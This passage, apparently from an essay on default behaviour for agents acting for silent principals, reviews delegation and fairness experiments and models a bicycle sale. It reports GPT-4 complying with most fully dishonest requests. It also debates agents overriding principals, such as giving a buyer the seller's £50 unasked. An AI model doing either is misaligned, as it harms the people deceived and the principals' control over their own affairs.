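In the experiments by Hamman and colleagues, recipients got far less when agents did the sharing. Principals never had to ask for a selfish division, because they could keep hiring agents who produced one. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, add that the agent feels it is only carrying out orders.

Their own experiments tested whom other people hold responsible. In Zurich, 920 students played in groups of four with 20 points to divide. One player, the dictator, could either give everybody 5 points or give 9 each to themselves and a second player, leaving 1 each for the other two. In some versions, the dictator could instead pass the decision to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair division. Some versions also let one of the two players who stood to lose spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

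When the second player chose the unfair division, the losers punished mainly that player and almost spared the dictator who had delegated the decision. Dictators delegated three times as often when the losers could punish as when they could not. Punishment could reduce a dictator who openly chose the unfair division from 9 points to 2. About 40% of second players chose unfairly, so delegating earned a dictator an average of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points, minus a little punishment, compared with 5 for choosing the fair division. In a version with ten rounds, dictators delegated more as time went on, and the losers did not learn to punish them for it.

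A seller might use a broker in the same way, to get £200 from a neighbour and stay on good terms with them. An agent that charged the neighbour £150 would be protecting a friendship that the seller had already protected by not dealing with the neighbour in person. But the experiment also shows that delegating a decision is different from ordering a selfish one, since six in ten of the second players chose the equal division even though it left both them and the dictator with 4 fewer points.

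Vague instructions can create a similar distance. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten private rolls of a die and paid them one cent per point reported, so lying was profitable. In the first study, with 597 participants, 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest if they had to specify the number to report for each roll, about 50% if they chose example data to train the machine, and about 15% if they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures.

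People who turned the dial did not have to write "report a six when you see a two". When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents. The way people gave instructions seems to have affected how much cheating they asked for more than whether the agent was a machine or a human. An agent may therefore get greedier answers if it offers its principal a slider from "fairness" to "profit" than if it asks for a written instruction.

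The agents' responses differed more than the requests did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, human agents complied with 42% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while the language model GPT-4 complied with 93%. In a version about evading tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparison shows that people who delegate to software may lose the check provided by a human agent's reluctance, which they never asked for and perhaps never noticed.

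Lying about a die differs from charging a high price. A seller who wants £200 is asking for something lawful, so they have less reason to use a dial to avoid saying what they want. The effect on prices could be much smaller than the effect on honesty.

### Deciding in advance

Other experiments found that people act more fairly through an agent. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), 197 Americans offered somebody a share of 20 lottery tickets, and the other person could refuse the offer. People who programmed a computer agent to make the offer offered 7.22 tickets on average, and people who made it directly offered 6.39. As shares of the £100 gain on the bicycle, those would be about £36 and £32.

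In a second experiment, people received a bad offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those who dealt directly accepted it 62% of the time, while those who had programmed an agent accepted it 39% of the time. The researchers then ran a third experiment, with 300 people, to find out why. Some participants had no agent but had to say beforehand which offers they would take. They accepted the bad offer 46% of the time, about as often as people with agents (45%) and less often than people who decided on the spot (60%). The difference apparently came from deciding in advance. People who have to set a policy for every possible offer may look for one principle that covers them all, and an even split is an easy one to find.

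Refusing to accept too little is not generosity, though De Melo and colleagues call both fairness. In their last experiment, 96 people sold mobile phones to a stubborn buyer whose offers followed a script. Only 23% of those who acted through an agent reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who bargained directly. Those who used an agent also made higher final demands, at 484 out of a possible 760 points compared with 307. A bicycle seller who gave instructions along these lines would be a little gentler with the buyer who will pay £200 and a good deal tougher with one who offers £105.

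These agents did exactly what people told them to, so the experiments didn't test what an agent should do without instructions. They still suggest that an agent guessing what its principal would have told it beforehand should assume a slightly more even split than the principal would choose in person. However, the difference in the first experiment was only £4 on a £100 gain and barely reached statistical significance.

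The people who use agents may also differ from those who don't. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals chose in each round whether to divide the money themselves or leave it to an agent. They kept the decision nearly half the time, and when they did, they gave less than agents did and less than people give in an ordinary dictator game. Principals who delegated in more than half of the rounds gave significantly more than those who delegated less often.

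If that pattern held for bicycles, sellers who use agents would be more generous than sellers overall. Suppose 60 out of 100 sellers want £200 and 40 want £150, and half of the first group but only a quarter of the second sell their bicycles themselves. Agents would then have 30 clients of each kind, although most sellers want £200.

Hamman and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with people using agents to give less. The two results are compatible if people who want to keep everything use an agent only when they expect it to keep everything for them. Selfish principals would then choose agents known for hard bargaining, and the rest would choose agents known for decency. The evidence does not yet settle which effect is larger for software. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list as an open question whether delegating to AI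 makes people more or less inclined to cooperate and be honest.

### What agents do with other people's money

An agent with no instructions might do what it would do for itself. Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2012), in *Playing the Trust Game with Other People's Money*, studied this using a trust game with 180 students in Norway. Each sender had 100 kroner, and the experimenters tripled whatever the sender passed on. In the new version, the money belonged to an absent client and the sender earned a fixed fee.

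Senders passed on an average of 59 kroner of a client's money and 65 kroner of their own, which is not a significant difference. They knew nothing about what their clients wanted, and generally treated the clients' money as they would have treated their own. This suits a client who resembles the sender, but a cautious client had no protection from a trusting sender.

The receivers did change their behaviour, returning 42% of what they had received when the sender's own money was at stake but only 31% when it belonged to a client. Clients ended up with 92 kroner on average, less than if their senders had passed on nothing, while people who played with their own money ended up with 113. Women accounted for the whole drop in returns. They returned 25% to clients and 44% to senders, while men returned about the same share to both, though only 14 men were receivers in the client version. Kvaløy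 and Luzuriaga suggest that women were responding to the sender's kindness, and taking a risk with somebody else's money shows little kindness.

People may therefore get less in return for kindness when an agent delivers it. A seller who personally knocks £30 off the price for a neighbour might get a lift to the station next month. If a broker gives the discount, the neighbour may thank the broker or nobody at all. A seller who is generous partly for the sake of the relationship then has less reason to want an agent to be generous, even if they feel the same about the neighbour.

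Judges and economists have worried about the opposite danger, that agents will be generous with other people's money. Szymczak (2026), in *Delegated Social Responsibility*, tested this with agents who chose how hard to work and how much to transfer to or from a third party. The agents earned a flat wage, and principals could not enforce the terms they set. Principals asked for targets limited by ethical concerns, which is some evidence that people don't always want the most an agent can get. On average, the agents took money from third parties rather than giving them the principals' money. Agents with kinder dispositions gave no more than the others but produced higher total returns.

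The terms of the contract influenced what agents did even though nobody could enforce them. This makes Megarry's fear in the miners' pension case, that trustees would use the fund to pursue their own convictions, seem less pressing for ordinary agents. It also makes the principal's silence riskier, because Szymczak's agents seem to have based their ethical choices largely on what the principal asked for. If a seller would have set a limit but never mentioned it, their agent might drive a harder bargain than they wanted.

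### What onlookers think proper

A principal may also care what other people will think of the agent's conduct. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In the British experiment, 1,153 people rated how socially appropriate it would be to divide £10 in each of 11 ways. Half rated a person's decision, and half rated a decision that a person had delegated to a language model. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people believe others consider appropriate.

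Both groups thought an equal split the most appropriate, but people rated eight of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when the model made them. The gap was larger for divisions that favoured the model's user. It was greatest for a division that gave the recipient £4, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the distance between "somewhat appropriate" and "somewhat inappropriate". Even the equal split was rated 0.20 lower when the model made it. Some people apparently dislike having a machine make this kind of decision at all, and no default could change that.

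In the American experiment, 1,505 people were asked about rejecting offers. On the whole, they did not think it less acceptable for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to reject it themselves. They thought it more acceptable for a person to reject a generous offer if it came from a model than if it came from another person, but equally acceptable to reject a stingy offer from either.

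These results suggest that delegating to software may protect a seller's reputation less than delegating to another player protected the dictators in Zurich. But they reflect the views of onlookers, and owners may want something different. Niszczota and Antoniou mention earlier research on self-driving cars, in which people agreed that a car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives but did not want such a car themselves. A seller could likewise think that agents should split gains evenly and still prefer one that doesn't.

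### When savers and shareholders vote

Pension savers and shareholders are principals with their own money at stake, and some have been asked what they want. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (*Get Real!*, 2021) worked with a Dutch pension fund that gave its members a vote on its policy. About two thirds of those who took part wanted the fund to do more to press companies on the United Nations' sustainable development goals. Support held up among people who expected this to reduce returns, and it stayed strong after the fund had put the decision into practice.

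A sceptic can reply that voting for a fair policy in a large vote costs a member very little. Suppose the policy would cost a member €500 and a single vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the matter. Voting for the policy then costs that member five cents on average, whereas a bicycle seller who wants to sell for less bears the full cost of the reduction.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, take a more favorable view of voting. They observe that shareholders also buy fair-trade coffee and accept some inconvenience to pollute less, so it would be odd if they wanted their companies to pursue only profit. A shareholder who votes has to consider which outcome they would choose if it were up to them, while one who sells to a ruthless bidder can tell themselves that the takeover would have gone ahead anyway. If every shareholder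 reasons like the seller, a company can end up behaving worse than any of its owners would like.

Their argument applies only to some kinds of generosity. If a company can only make a donation that its shareholders could make just as well, it should pay out the profit and let them decide. It has a reason to give up profit when earning it causes harm that is expensive to undo. The drummer's flat fits this second case, because the landlord gains £20 a month and would have to pay the neighbour £50 to make up for the noise. The bicycle is closer to the donation, because a seller who receives £200 can give £50 back to the buyer at a cost of only £50. Votes by savers are therefore better evidence for sparing the neighbour than for lowering the price to the buyer.

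Large fund companies have also begun to let investors choose how their funds vote. In Vanguard's early trials, only a small fraction of eligible investors made a choice. They split among Vanguard's own policy, a policy of voting as each company's board recommended, and one that gave more weight to environmental and social concerns. Most principals stayed silent even when asked, so whoever set the default policy decided far more votes than the investors who chose.

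### Which behaviour should an agent copy?

Suppose a seller would share the gain if they sold the bicycle themselves, but would happily keep using a broker who never shares. The agent has to decide whether the seller's own behavior or their willingness to keep the broker shows what they want.

One answer is that the agent should do what the seller would do in person. On this view, hiring an agent doesn't change what people value and only makes it easier for them not to think about those values. The die-roll studies support this, since people asked for much less cheating when they had to spell out what they wanted than when they could turn a dial. An agent that accepts this answer should charge what the seller would charge at the door, knowing that the buyer would pay £200.

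The other answer is that people show what they want when nobody can blame them for it. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim in which chance sometimes imposed a bad outcome on the recipient, who could not tell whether chance or the dictator was responsible. Dictators tended to choose the bad outcome themselves when it could be blamed on chance. If people share mainly to avoid looking mean, a seller who is out of sight gains nothing by giving up the £50, so the agent should simply charge £200.

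Both answers can be true of one person whose values stay the same. In the formula by Cappelen and colleagues, a seller who thinks an equal split is fair, and whose discomfort with unfairness, γ, is 5, wants £170. If using an agent halves how responsible the seller feels, γ is in effect 2.5 and the seller wants £190. If using an agent cuts that feeling to a quarter, the seller wants the full £200.

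The answer depends partly on whether a seller who uses an agent is less responsible or only feels less responsible. The buyer pays the same £190 either way, and the money goes to the seller. If the seller is still fully responsible, the weaker feeling is a mistake and £170 is the better guess. If some responsibility passes to the agent, the agent can't excuse itself by saying it was only following orders, because then the buyer's interests would be ignored without anyone having decided to ignore them.

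An agent that corrects its principal's conscience can easily impose its own. It may think a seller is ignoring their conscience when they have simply decided to get a good price. How the principal came to have the agent is useful evidence. If a seller compared three brokers and picked the one known for squeezing buyers, the agent should respect that choice. But using whatever assistant came with their phone is very little evidence of how a seller wants to treat a student buyer.

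Even a deliberate choice of agent can be hard to interpret, because people also choose agents for the effect on others. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyses a market in which everyone can use either an AI system that always cooperates or one that leaves them free to cheat. Suppose two people get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Some people are selfish. Others get satisfaction from mutual cooperation worth an extra 3 points, so they will cooperate if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to. If only three in ten people are like this and nobody can recognise them, they all cheat to protect themselves.

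In one model, cooperators can win trust by using an AI system that visibly can't cheat, because other cooperators can then safely cooperate with them. But selfish people can see the restriction too, and they exploit it, earning 5 points while the user gets nothing. People with higher earnings become more common over time, so selfish people gradually replace the cooperators until nobody wants the restricted system. This need not happen if users can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI system is free to cheat. The model is theoretical and has only two types of people, but it shows that a principal might choose a fair agent to win trust, or avoid one for fear of being exploited, whatever they feel about the other side.

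An agent's reports can also change what the seller wants. A broker who sends £200 and a one-line receipt leaves the seller as comfortable as the principals in the delegation experiments. If the broker adds that the buyer was a student who had hoped to pay £150, the seller has the money and knows what the dictator in a dictator game knows. A seller who then keeps all of it has made that choice personally. Some sellers would be grateful for the chance to send £50 back, but others hired a broker to avoid learning such details.

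## Should an agent choose the most ethical option until told otherwise?

An agent that can't find out how fair its principal is could choose the most ethical option instead of guessing. It would do so even if most principals would have chosen something else. Defenders of this default have to show that a principal who says nothing has a weaker claim on the agent than the person its choice will affect, but they don't have to show that people are generous.

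### Why silence might favour the third party

The neighbour below the drummer's flat can't bargain over the lease or hire an agent to do it. The landlord could have settled the matter with one sentence of instruction. If someone has to lose because the landlord said nothing, it seems fairer for the landlord to bear the loss. This argument is weaker for the buyer of the bicycle, who can haggle, though the buyer doesn't know that the seller would accept £100.

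The ethical default also works as a penalty default, because it gives a principal who wants a hard bargain a reason to say so. A seller who wants the last £50 from a student has to ask for it, and can't later blame the broker. Principals in the delegation experiments got selfish outcomes without requesting them. If they'd had to ask, some would have done so, and others might have found that they didn't want the money enough to ask for it.

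Agents are also responsible for what they do. A broker who acts harshly without being told to can't offer even the often poor excuse of following instructions, and has only a guess about what the principal wanted. The defence lawyers who kept quiet about David Spaulding's aneurysm did so without instructions from their client.

Judges may already fill gaps in contracts in a similar way. On the conventional account, a judge interpreting a contract looks first at its express words, then at how the parties have carried it out, how they dealt with each other before and what is customary in their trade. The judge turns to default rules only if these sources don't settle the question, and to general standards of reasonableness last of all. In *The inverted hierarchy of contract interpretation and supplementation*, the legal scholar Eyal Zamir (1997) argues that the real order is closer to the reverse,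 with reasonableness and good faith at the top. He thinks this order describes what courts do, fits how contracting parties behave and is ethically better, partly because it makes exchanges fairer. He also defends it as a way of carrying out what the parties intended.

If Zamir is right, the rules for filling gaps in a contract reflect the community's existing expectation that people will deal with each other with some decency. An agent could interpret a principal's silence in the same way and presume that the seller took fair dealing for granted. Ordinary fair dealing is a modest standard, though. It rules out describing a cracked frame as sound, and perhaps charging a desperate buyer ten times the usual price, but few people would say that a seller violates it by accepting £200 from someone willing to pay £200. Zamir's argument therefore supports a default of ordinary decency better than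 it supports a default of choosing the most ethical option.

### Three fair ways to divide £1,000

An agent can't take the most ethical option without knowing which one it is. Suppose two people invest in a joint venture, and luck decides each one's rate of return. One invests £200 and gets back £800. The other invests £100 and gets back £200. Together they have £1,000, and an agent acting for the larger investor has to propose how to divide it.

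Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, ran an experiment of this kind with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student received 300 kroner of credit and was randomly assigned a rate of return that would double or quadruple any investment. After investing in two games with different partners, the students proposed how to divide the joint income from each game.

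If the two players invest *q*₁ and *q*₂ at returns of *a*₁ and *a*₂, the total is *X* = *a*₁*q*₁ + *a*₂*q*₂. Someone who wants equal shares gives the first player *X*/2. Someone who thinks people should be held responsible for their choices but not their luck gives the first player *q*₁/(*q*₁ + *q*₂) of the total. Someone who thinks people should keep what they produce gives the first player *a*₁*q*₁. The table applies these ideals to the £1,000 and shows Cappelen and colleagues' estimate of the share of students who held each one.

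| Fairness ideal | Larger investor | Smaller investor | Students holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £500 | £500 | 43.5% |
| Shares by investment | £667 | £333 | 38.1% |
| Shares by output | £800 | £200 | 18.4% |

Most students kept more than they thought fair, so their offers did not directly reveal their ideals. The researchers inferred the ideals from how offers changed with investments and returns.

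Most of the disagreement seems sincere, and not a result of people adopting whichever ideal pays them best. A student who chose an ideal that way could have justified keeping 59.3% on average when the two players differed in investment or return, compared with 50% when they were identical. The students kept 73% when the players differed and 71% when they were identical, a gap that could easily be chance.

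This is awkward for the most-ethical default. An agent that believes in equal shares leaves the larger investor with £300 less than one that believes in shares by output, yet both can say they took the most ethical option. Zamir's appeal to a community's standards doesn't resolve the difference, since even students at a single business school were divided. Fehr and Charness also report large cultural differences in how luck affects people's views of fairness. And whichever ideal the agent chose, it would give away more than most people do, since 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required.

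Even an agent with excellent moral judgment might not be the right one to decide. Stone considers the idea that people who are uncertain about justice should do whatever is most likely to be right, and objects that this could leave the decision to a small group of moral experts, when the people whose rights are at stake should work out an answer together. She adds that parties who expected a court to apply its own view of justice would bargain with that view in mind instead of forming their own. But under her argument the buyer should have a say too, so the seller can't decide alone.

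### Generosity with someone else's money

People who agree on which act would be best often think that nobody has to do it. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. If the bicycle's brake cable is about to snap, the seller ought to tell the buyer. Taking £50 off so that a student can afford lights and a lock would be kind, but on most views a seller who charges £200 has done nothing wrong.

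The most-ethical default treats both acts alike, because it aims at the best option whether or not morality requires it. But if the discount is optional, morality leaves the choice to the seller, and an agent that grants it unasked makes that choice for them. The agent is not being generous either, since it gives up nothing of its own, just as a waiter who hands out free puddings gives away what the restaurant has paid for.

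Some moral theories, such as strict utilitarianism, require everyone to always do whatever produces the most good. This makes the default harder to defend, because making a bicycle cheaper for someone who was willing to pay full price is rarely the best use of £200. An agent that followed the theory might sell the bicycle for £200 and give the money to a charity that protects children from malaria, and few people would hire it again.

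Defenders can reply that the agent should consider only choices within its errand, such as the price and the buyer. This restriction is sensible, but it comes from the agent's role, not from what would do the most good. Defenders who accept it concede that the role limits how much good an agent may do with its principal's property.

### Does keeping a default mean agreeing to it?

The seller's complaint about the lost £50 would be much weaker if they had agreed to the discount. Defenders can say that a seller who knows the agent will split the gain and doesn't object has agreed to it. Whether this is true depends on why people keep defaults, and some of the best evidence on this comes from electricity bills.

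*Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) reports a randomized trial in Germany in which some households had to opt in to electricity from renewable sources and others got it unless they opted out. The trial covered nearly 42,000 households, and the green tariff cost about $21 a year more, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*. About 7% of households took the green tariff when they had to opt in, and about 70% kept it when it was the default.

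Households were assigned to an offer at random, so the two groups should have had similar preferences. If keeping a default means agreeing to it, 93% of households would agree to the ordinary tariff and 70% to the green one. At least 63% would therefore agree to whichever tariff the company selected for them. Keeping the default can't show that people wanted the green tariff, just as a seller's failure to object can't show that the seller wanted to split the gain.

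Follow-up experiments by Ebeling and Lotz suggested that unawareness was not driving the result. Lotz thinks that people who see themselves as green find it easy to make excuses for not signing up, but hard to say no to a good cause. This is a mixed result for defenders of the most-ethical default. A household that notices the green tariff and keeps it has, in some sense, chosen it. But if people stay silent because refusing is uncomfortable, their silence is weak evidence of agreement. The penalty argument relied on this discomfort to make principals think twice before asking for a selfish outcome. An agent can therefore infer less from a principal's silence when the default discourages such requests more strongly.

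The problem doesn't necessarily go away with time. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, studied over 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses in Switzerland whose suppliers had made renewable energy the standard option. Around 80% stayed with it, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years.

Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, compared the electricity contracts people had with the ones they said they wanted. Since 2013, a supplier in a Swiss city had offered five contracts, from cheap and less green to expensive and very green, with a fairly green one as the default. Four years later, the researchers asked customers to choose from the same five with none selected in advance. Of the 892 respondents on the default contract, 275 chose it, 371 chose a cheaper one and 246 chose a greener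 one.

These choices were hypothetical, and some of the mismatch is noise. Even among customers who had actively picked another contract, 40% gave a survey answer that didn't match their contract, compared with 69% of customers on the default. *Defaults in Green Electricity Markets* (Ghesla, 2017) had already found, in a laboratory experiment with real incentives, that green defaults with a small extra cost did not match participants' preferences.

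The Swiss default was hardest on people with little money. About half of the default customers with household incomes of up to 6,000 francs a month wanted a cheaper contract, compared with a third of those with more than 10,000. Poorer customers tended to be less informed about the choice and were more likely to see the default as a recommendation. Ghesla and colleagues compare its effect to a hidden tax on the poor. Similarly, a poor seller who never reads the broker's terms could lose £50 to a richer buyer.

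Lotz warned against reading too much into the German result, because the green tariff was so cheap there. People who wouldn't bother to save $21 a year might well object to losing £50 on a bicycle. The evidence is more relevant to an agent that makes many decisions too small to be worth complaining about.

Asking principals afterwards may not reveal what they wanted either. *Enhanced "Green Nudging"* describes a study by Pichert and Katsikopoulos in which consumers whose default was green electricity demanded more money to give it up than they would have paid to get it. A seller who says they are happy with £150 may be happy because that is what they got.

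An agent could try to make silence better evidence of agreement by explaining its default. *Beyond Standard Defaults* cites earlier research in which giving a reason for a default steered most people towards it while helping a minority with different interests choose something else. In the paper's own three studies, however, giving a reason led more people to choose green products, apparently because they felt less pushed. An explanation might help a dissatisfied seller speak up, or it might remove the irritation that would have led them to object.

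### Principals who go elsewhere

The Swiss customers in the survey couldn't change supplier, because the company had a local monopoly, but most people who dislike a broker's habits can find another broker.

Suppose a broker for 100 sellers starts splitting gains equally, although 60 of them want £200. Of those 60, 20 tell the broker, 20 never notice, and 20 move to a broker with no scruples. The default still helps the 60 buyers who now pay £150. But the 20 buyers whose sellers left must deal with a broker who won't split the gains or mention a worn brake cable. If the first broker had asked for the full price and insisted only on mentioning the brakes, all 60 of those sellers might have stayed.

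The broker can reply that it is not responsible for what its rivals do. This is a good reply when the seller wants to hide the worn cable, because no agent should conceal a danger just to keep a client. It is less convincing when the seller left because of a £50 discount they were entitled to refuse.

If the law imposed the default on every broker, nobody could avoid it. A default that people can't avoid and rarely change works much like a fixed rule. In a later work, *Disclosures, Defaults, and Mandatory Rules*, Zamir argues that there is no clear boundary between defaults and mandatory rules, and challenges the idea that only mandatory rules restrict people's freedom. Anyone who would oppose a law that made sellers split their gains therefore has some reason to be wary of a default with nearly the same effect.

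### Avoiding wrongs without pursuing the best

A narrower version of the default has the agent presume only that its principal doesn't want to wrong anybody. It would warn the buyer about the brakes, but it wouldn't lower the price merely because a lower price seemed more admirable. Much of the case for the original default still holds, because the neighbour gets some protection, the agent takes responsibility for its own conduct, and a principal who wants something nasty has to ask for it.

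The agent needs less moral theory for this, because people who disagree about the ideal often agree about what is unacceptable. In the £1,000 example, the three ideals give the smaller investor £500, £333 or £200, so an offer of £100 is unfair under all three. But the agent shouldn't treat every unfair offer as a wrong that its principal would want to avoid, since most of the Norwegian students made offers below all three ideals. The narrower version is most plausible for deception, danger and serious harm to outsiders. The drummer is a borderline case, because people in flats have to put up with some noise.

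Some of these presumptions should be harder to override than others. *A Theory of Mandatory Rules* argues that the case for protecting outsiders with fixed rules is strongest where procedural rules alone probably wouldn't work. For example, making the landlord sign a second form does little for the neighbour. Ungerer (2026), in *Default Rules*, discusses "semi-defaults", which are common in consumer protection and limit changes in one direction. An agent could treat the warning about the brakes this way. The seller could tell it to have the cable replaced as well, but could not tell it to keep quiet.

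But the narrower version doesn't determine the price of the bicycle, so the agent still needs another basis for deciding what the seller would want.

### Weighing several moral views

An agent that doesn't know which moral view is correct could weight each one by how credible it is. Suppose, in the £1,000 example, that it is 45% confident in equal shares, 35% in shares by investment and 20% in shares by output. If it follows the most credible view, the larger investor gets £500. If it minimizes the expected distance from the right answer, the larger investor gets £667. If it minimizes the expected squared distance, because large injustices are disproportionately bad, the larger investor gets about £618. People could still dispute how the agent should combine the views, but the range of answers is now narrower.

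Weighing is more helpful when one view sees more at stake than another. Imagine that the agent is unsure whether the landlord has to take the neighbour into account. If so, choosing the drummer is £30 a month worse overall. If not, it is simply £20 better. When *c* is the agent's confidence that the neighbour counts, the expected value of choosing the drummer is

−30*c* + 20(1 − *c*) = 20 − 50*c*.

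This is negative whenever *c* is above 0.4. An agent that is 45% confident that the neighbour counts should therefore choose the quiet tenant, even though it thinks the neighbour probably doesn't count.

The calculation assumes that a pound matters equally on both views. If, on one view, the drumming violates a right that no sum of money can outweigh, there is no obvious way to weigh that violation against £20 of rent. An agent that gave such a view infinite weight would have to follow it no matter how implausible it was.

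The agent must also weigh moral views about its own role, such as the credible view that nobody should give away a client's money without permission. This view counts heavily against giving a stranger a £50 discount, but hardly at all against a warning that costs the seller little and could save the buyer from a serious accident. An agent that is uncertain about ethics but takes this view seriously will often end up close to the narrower default, where it prevents serious harm and lets the seller decide whether to make gifts.

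## What does a wrong guess cost, and when should the agent ask?

Any default will sometimes lead an agent to take £200 for a seller who wanted to share, or £150 for a seller who wanted everything. One mistake may be worse than the other, so an agent that can't find out what its principal wants should consider how bad each would be as well as how likely it is.

### The cost of each mistake

In this simplified version of the bicycle sale, the agent can only keep the whole £100 gain for the seller or split it equally with the buyer. We also assume that selfish sellers have a β of 0 and all the others have a β of 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration.

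A selfish seller values keeping everything at 100 and an equal split at 50, so they lose 50 units if the agent splits equally against their wishes. A fair-minded seller values keeping everything at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 and an equal split at 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. They lose only 10 units if the agent drives an unwanted hard bargain, because the extra £50 partly makes up for the unfairness.

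If *s* is the share of selfish sellers, the expected loss is 50*s* from splitting and 10(1 − *s*) from keeping. In the Swiss public samples that Fehr and Charness report, 14.8% of people were predominantly selfish in 2017 and 24% in 2020.

| Share of selfish sellers | Expected loss from splitting | Expected loss from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8% (2017) | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| 24% (2020) | 12.0 | 7.6 |

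Splitting is the better default with the 2017 figure, and keeping is better with the 2020 figure. The ranking changes when one seller in six is selfish. Few agents could know their clients well enough to say whether the share of selfish sellers among them is above or below that threshold, since two surveys of the same country three years apart gave figures on opposite sides of it.

The result is just as sensitive to the value of 0.6. If the fair-minded sellers had a β of 0.75, a hard bargain would leave them 25 units worse off, and splitting would be better unless more than a third of sellers were selfish. But 0.6 may be too high. If 24% of people have a β of 0, the others need to average only about 0.51 to produce the dictator-game average of 0.387. At that β, a hard bargain leaves a seller just one unit worse off, so keeping would be better if more than about one seller in 50 was selfish.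 The dictator-game average comes largely from students, though, so it may be too low for Swiss adults.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

The calculation treats a selfish seller's loss of 50 units and a fair-minded seller's loss of 10 units as if they were on the same scale, but the experiments can't establish that. They show what each person prefers, and doubling every number in one person's formula wouldn't change that person's choices. The formula sets the scale by making the two weights add up to one, which is convenient but arbitrary.

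The agent could instead measure each mistake by the money that would make up for it. A selfish seller who got an equal split would need another £50. A fair-minded seller who got the whole £100 would need another £25 to be as content as with an equal split, since 0.4 × 125 = 50. Or the agent could count every disappointed principal equally, as in a vote.

| How the agent compares losses | Selfish seller, unwanted split | Fair-minded seller, unwanted hard bargain | Keeping is better if the selfish share is above |
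|---|---|---|---|
| The formula's own units | 50 | 10 | one in six |
| Money that would make up for it | £50 | £25 | one in three |
| Every disappointment counts the same | 1 | 1 | one in two |

If the agent measures wrong guesses in money or by the number of disappointments, splitting is better in both Swiss samples. The case for keeping in 2020 therefore depends on which scale the agent uses, and we can't settle that choice by surveying people's preferences.

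None of the scales is obviously right. Measuring in money gives far more weight to people who care little about their own gain. A seller with a β of 0.9 would need another £400 to make up for a hard bargain, so one such seller would outweigh eight selfish ones. Counting disappointments avoids this, but it treats a seller who barely minds the same as one who is furious. The calculations below use the formula's own units unless otherwise noted.

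### If the seller can pass the money on

A fair-minded seller who receives £200 can send £50 to the buyer and end up with the split they wanted. If a fraction *r* of fair-minded sellers would do this, the expected loss from keeping falls to 10(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*). With the 2017 figure, keeping becomes the better default once 13% of them would send the money. If the agent measures losses in money, the threshold is 65%.

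Some sellers would never find out they had anything to correct, and the German electricity trial suggests that inertia would stop others. But 13% is not many, and an agent could raise the number by offering to make the payment itself.

### If the buyer's gain counts too

So far, the buyer has mattered only through the seller's feelings. An equal split gives the buyer £50 more than a hard bargain does, whatever the seller is like. If the agent also gives each pound of that gain its own weight *w*, the value of splitting rises by 50*w*. With the 2020 figure, splitting becomes the better default when 12 − 50*w* is less than 7.6, or when *w* is above about 0.09. So an agent that values a pound for the buyer at 10p or more should split by default.

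The agent can give the buyer's gain some weight of its own without counting the buyer twice. Fair-minded sellers already put a weight of 0.6 on that gain, but their satisfaction that the buyer did well is separate from the gain itself, and a selfish seller's buyer has not otherwise been counted at all. The objection that a loyal agent should give the buyer no weight of its own is harder to answer, because even a tiny weight determines the result here.

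The threshold rises if some sellers would return money after a hard bargain. If half of the fair-minded sellers in the 2020 sample would send £50 back, keeping the money would cost the sellers less, and some buyers would get their money anyway. Splitting would then be better only if the weight on the buyer were above about 0.26.

### Limiting the worst regret

An agent that has no idea how many sellers are selfish can't calculate an expected loss, but it could choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Splitting risks a loss of 50 and keeping risks a loss of 10, so under this rule it should keep everything for the seller.

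If the agent can name any price, it can do slightly better. The price with the smallest worst loss is about £192, where a selfish seller loses 8.3 units compared with the £200 they wanted, and a fair-minded seller loses 8.3 compared with an equal split. The same reasoning gives about £183 if losses are measured in money, and £175 if every disappointment counts the same.

These compromises, like an average of what people want, suit neither kind of seller. An agent that trusts its estimate of *s* doesn't need them, because in this model one of the two extremes always has an expected loss at least as low as any price in between. The compromise protects an agent whose estimate could be badly wrong. But the rule doesn't depend on evidence, so the agent would still charge £192 if 99 sellers in 100 wanted to share.

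### What an answer is worth

A true answer from the seller would let the agent avoid the whole loss, so the answer is worth the expected loss of the best default, which is 7.4 units with the 2017 figure and 7.6 with the 2020 figure. In this model, its maximum value is 8.3 units, when exactly one seller in six is selfish. For a £100 gain, the agent should ask if the question would be less than about £7 worth of trouble for the seller.

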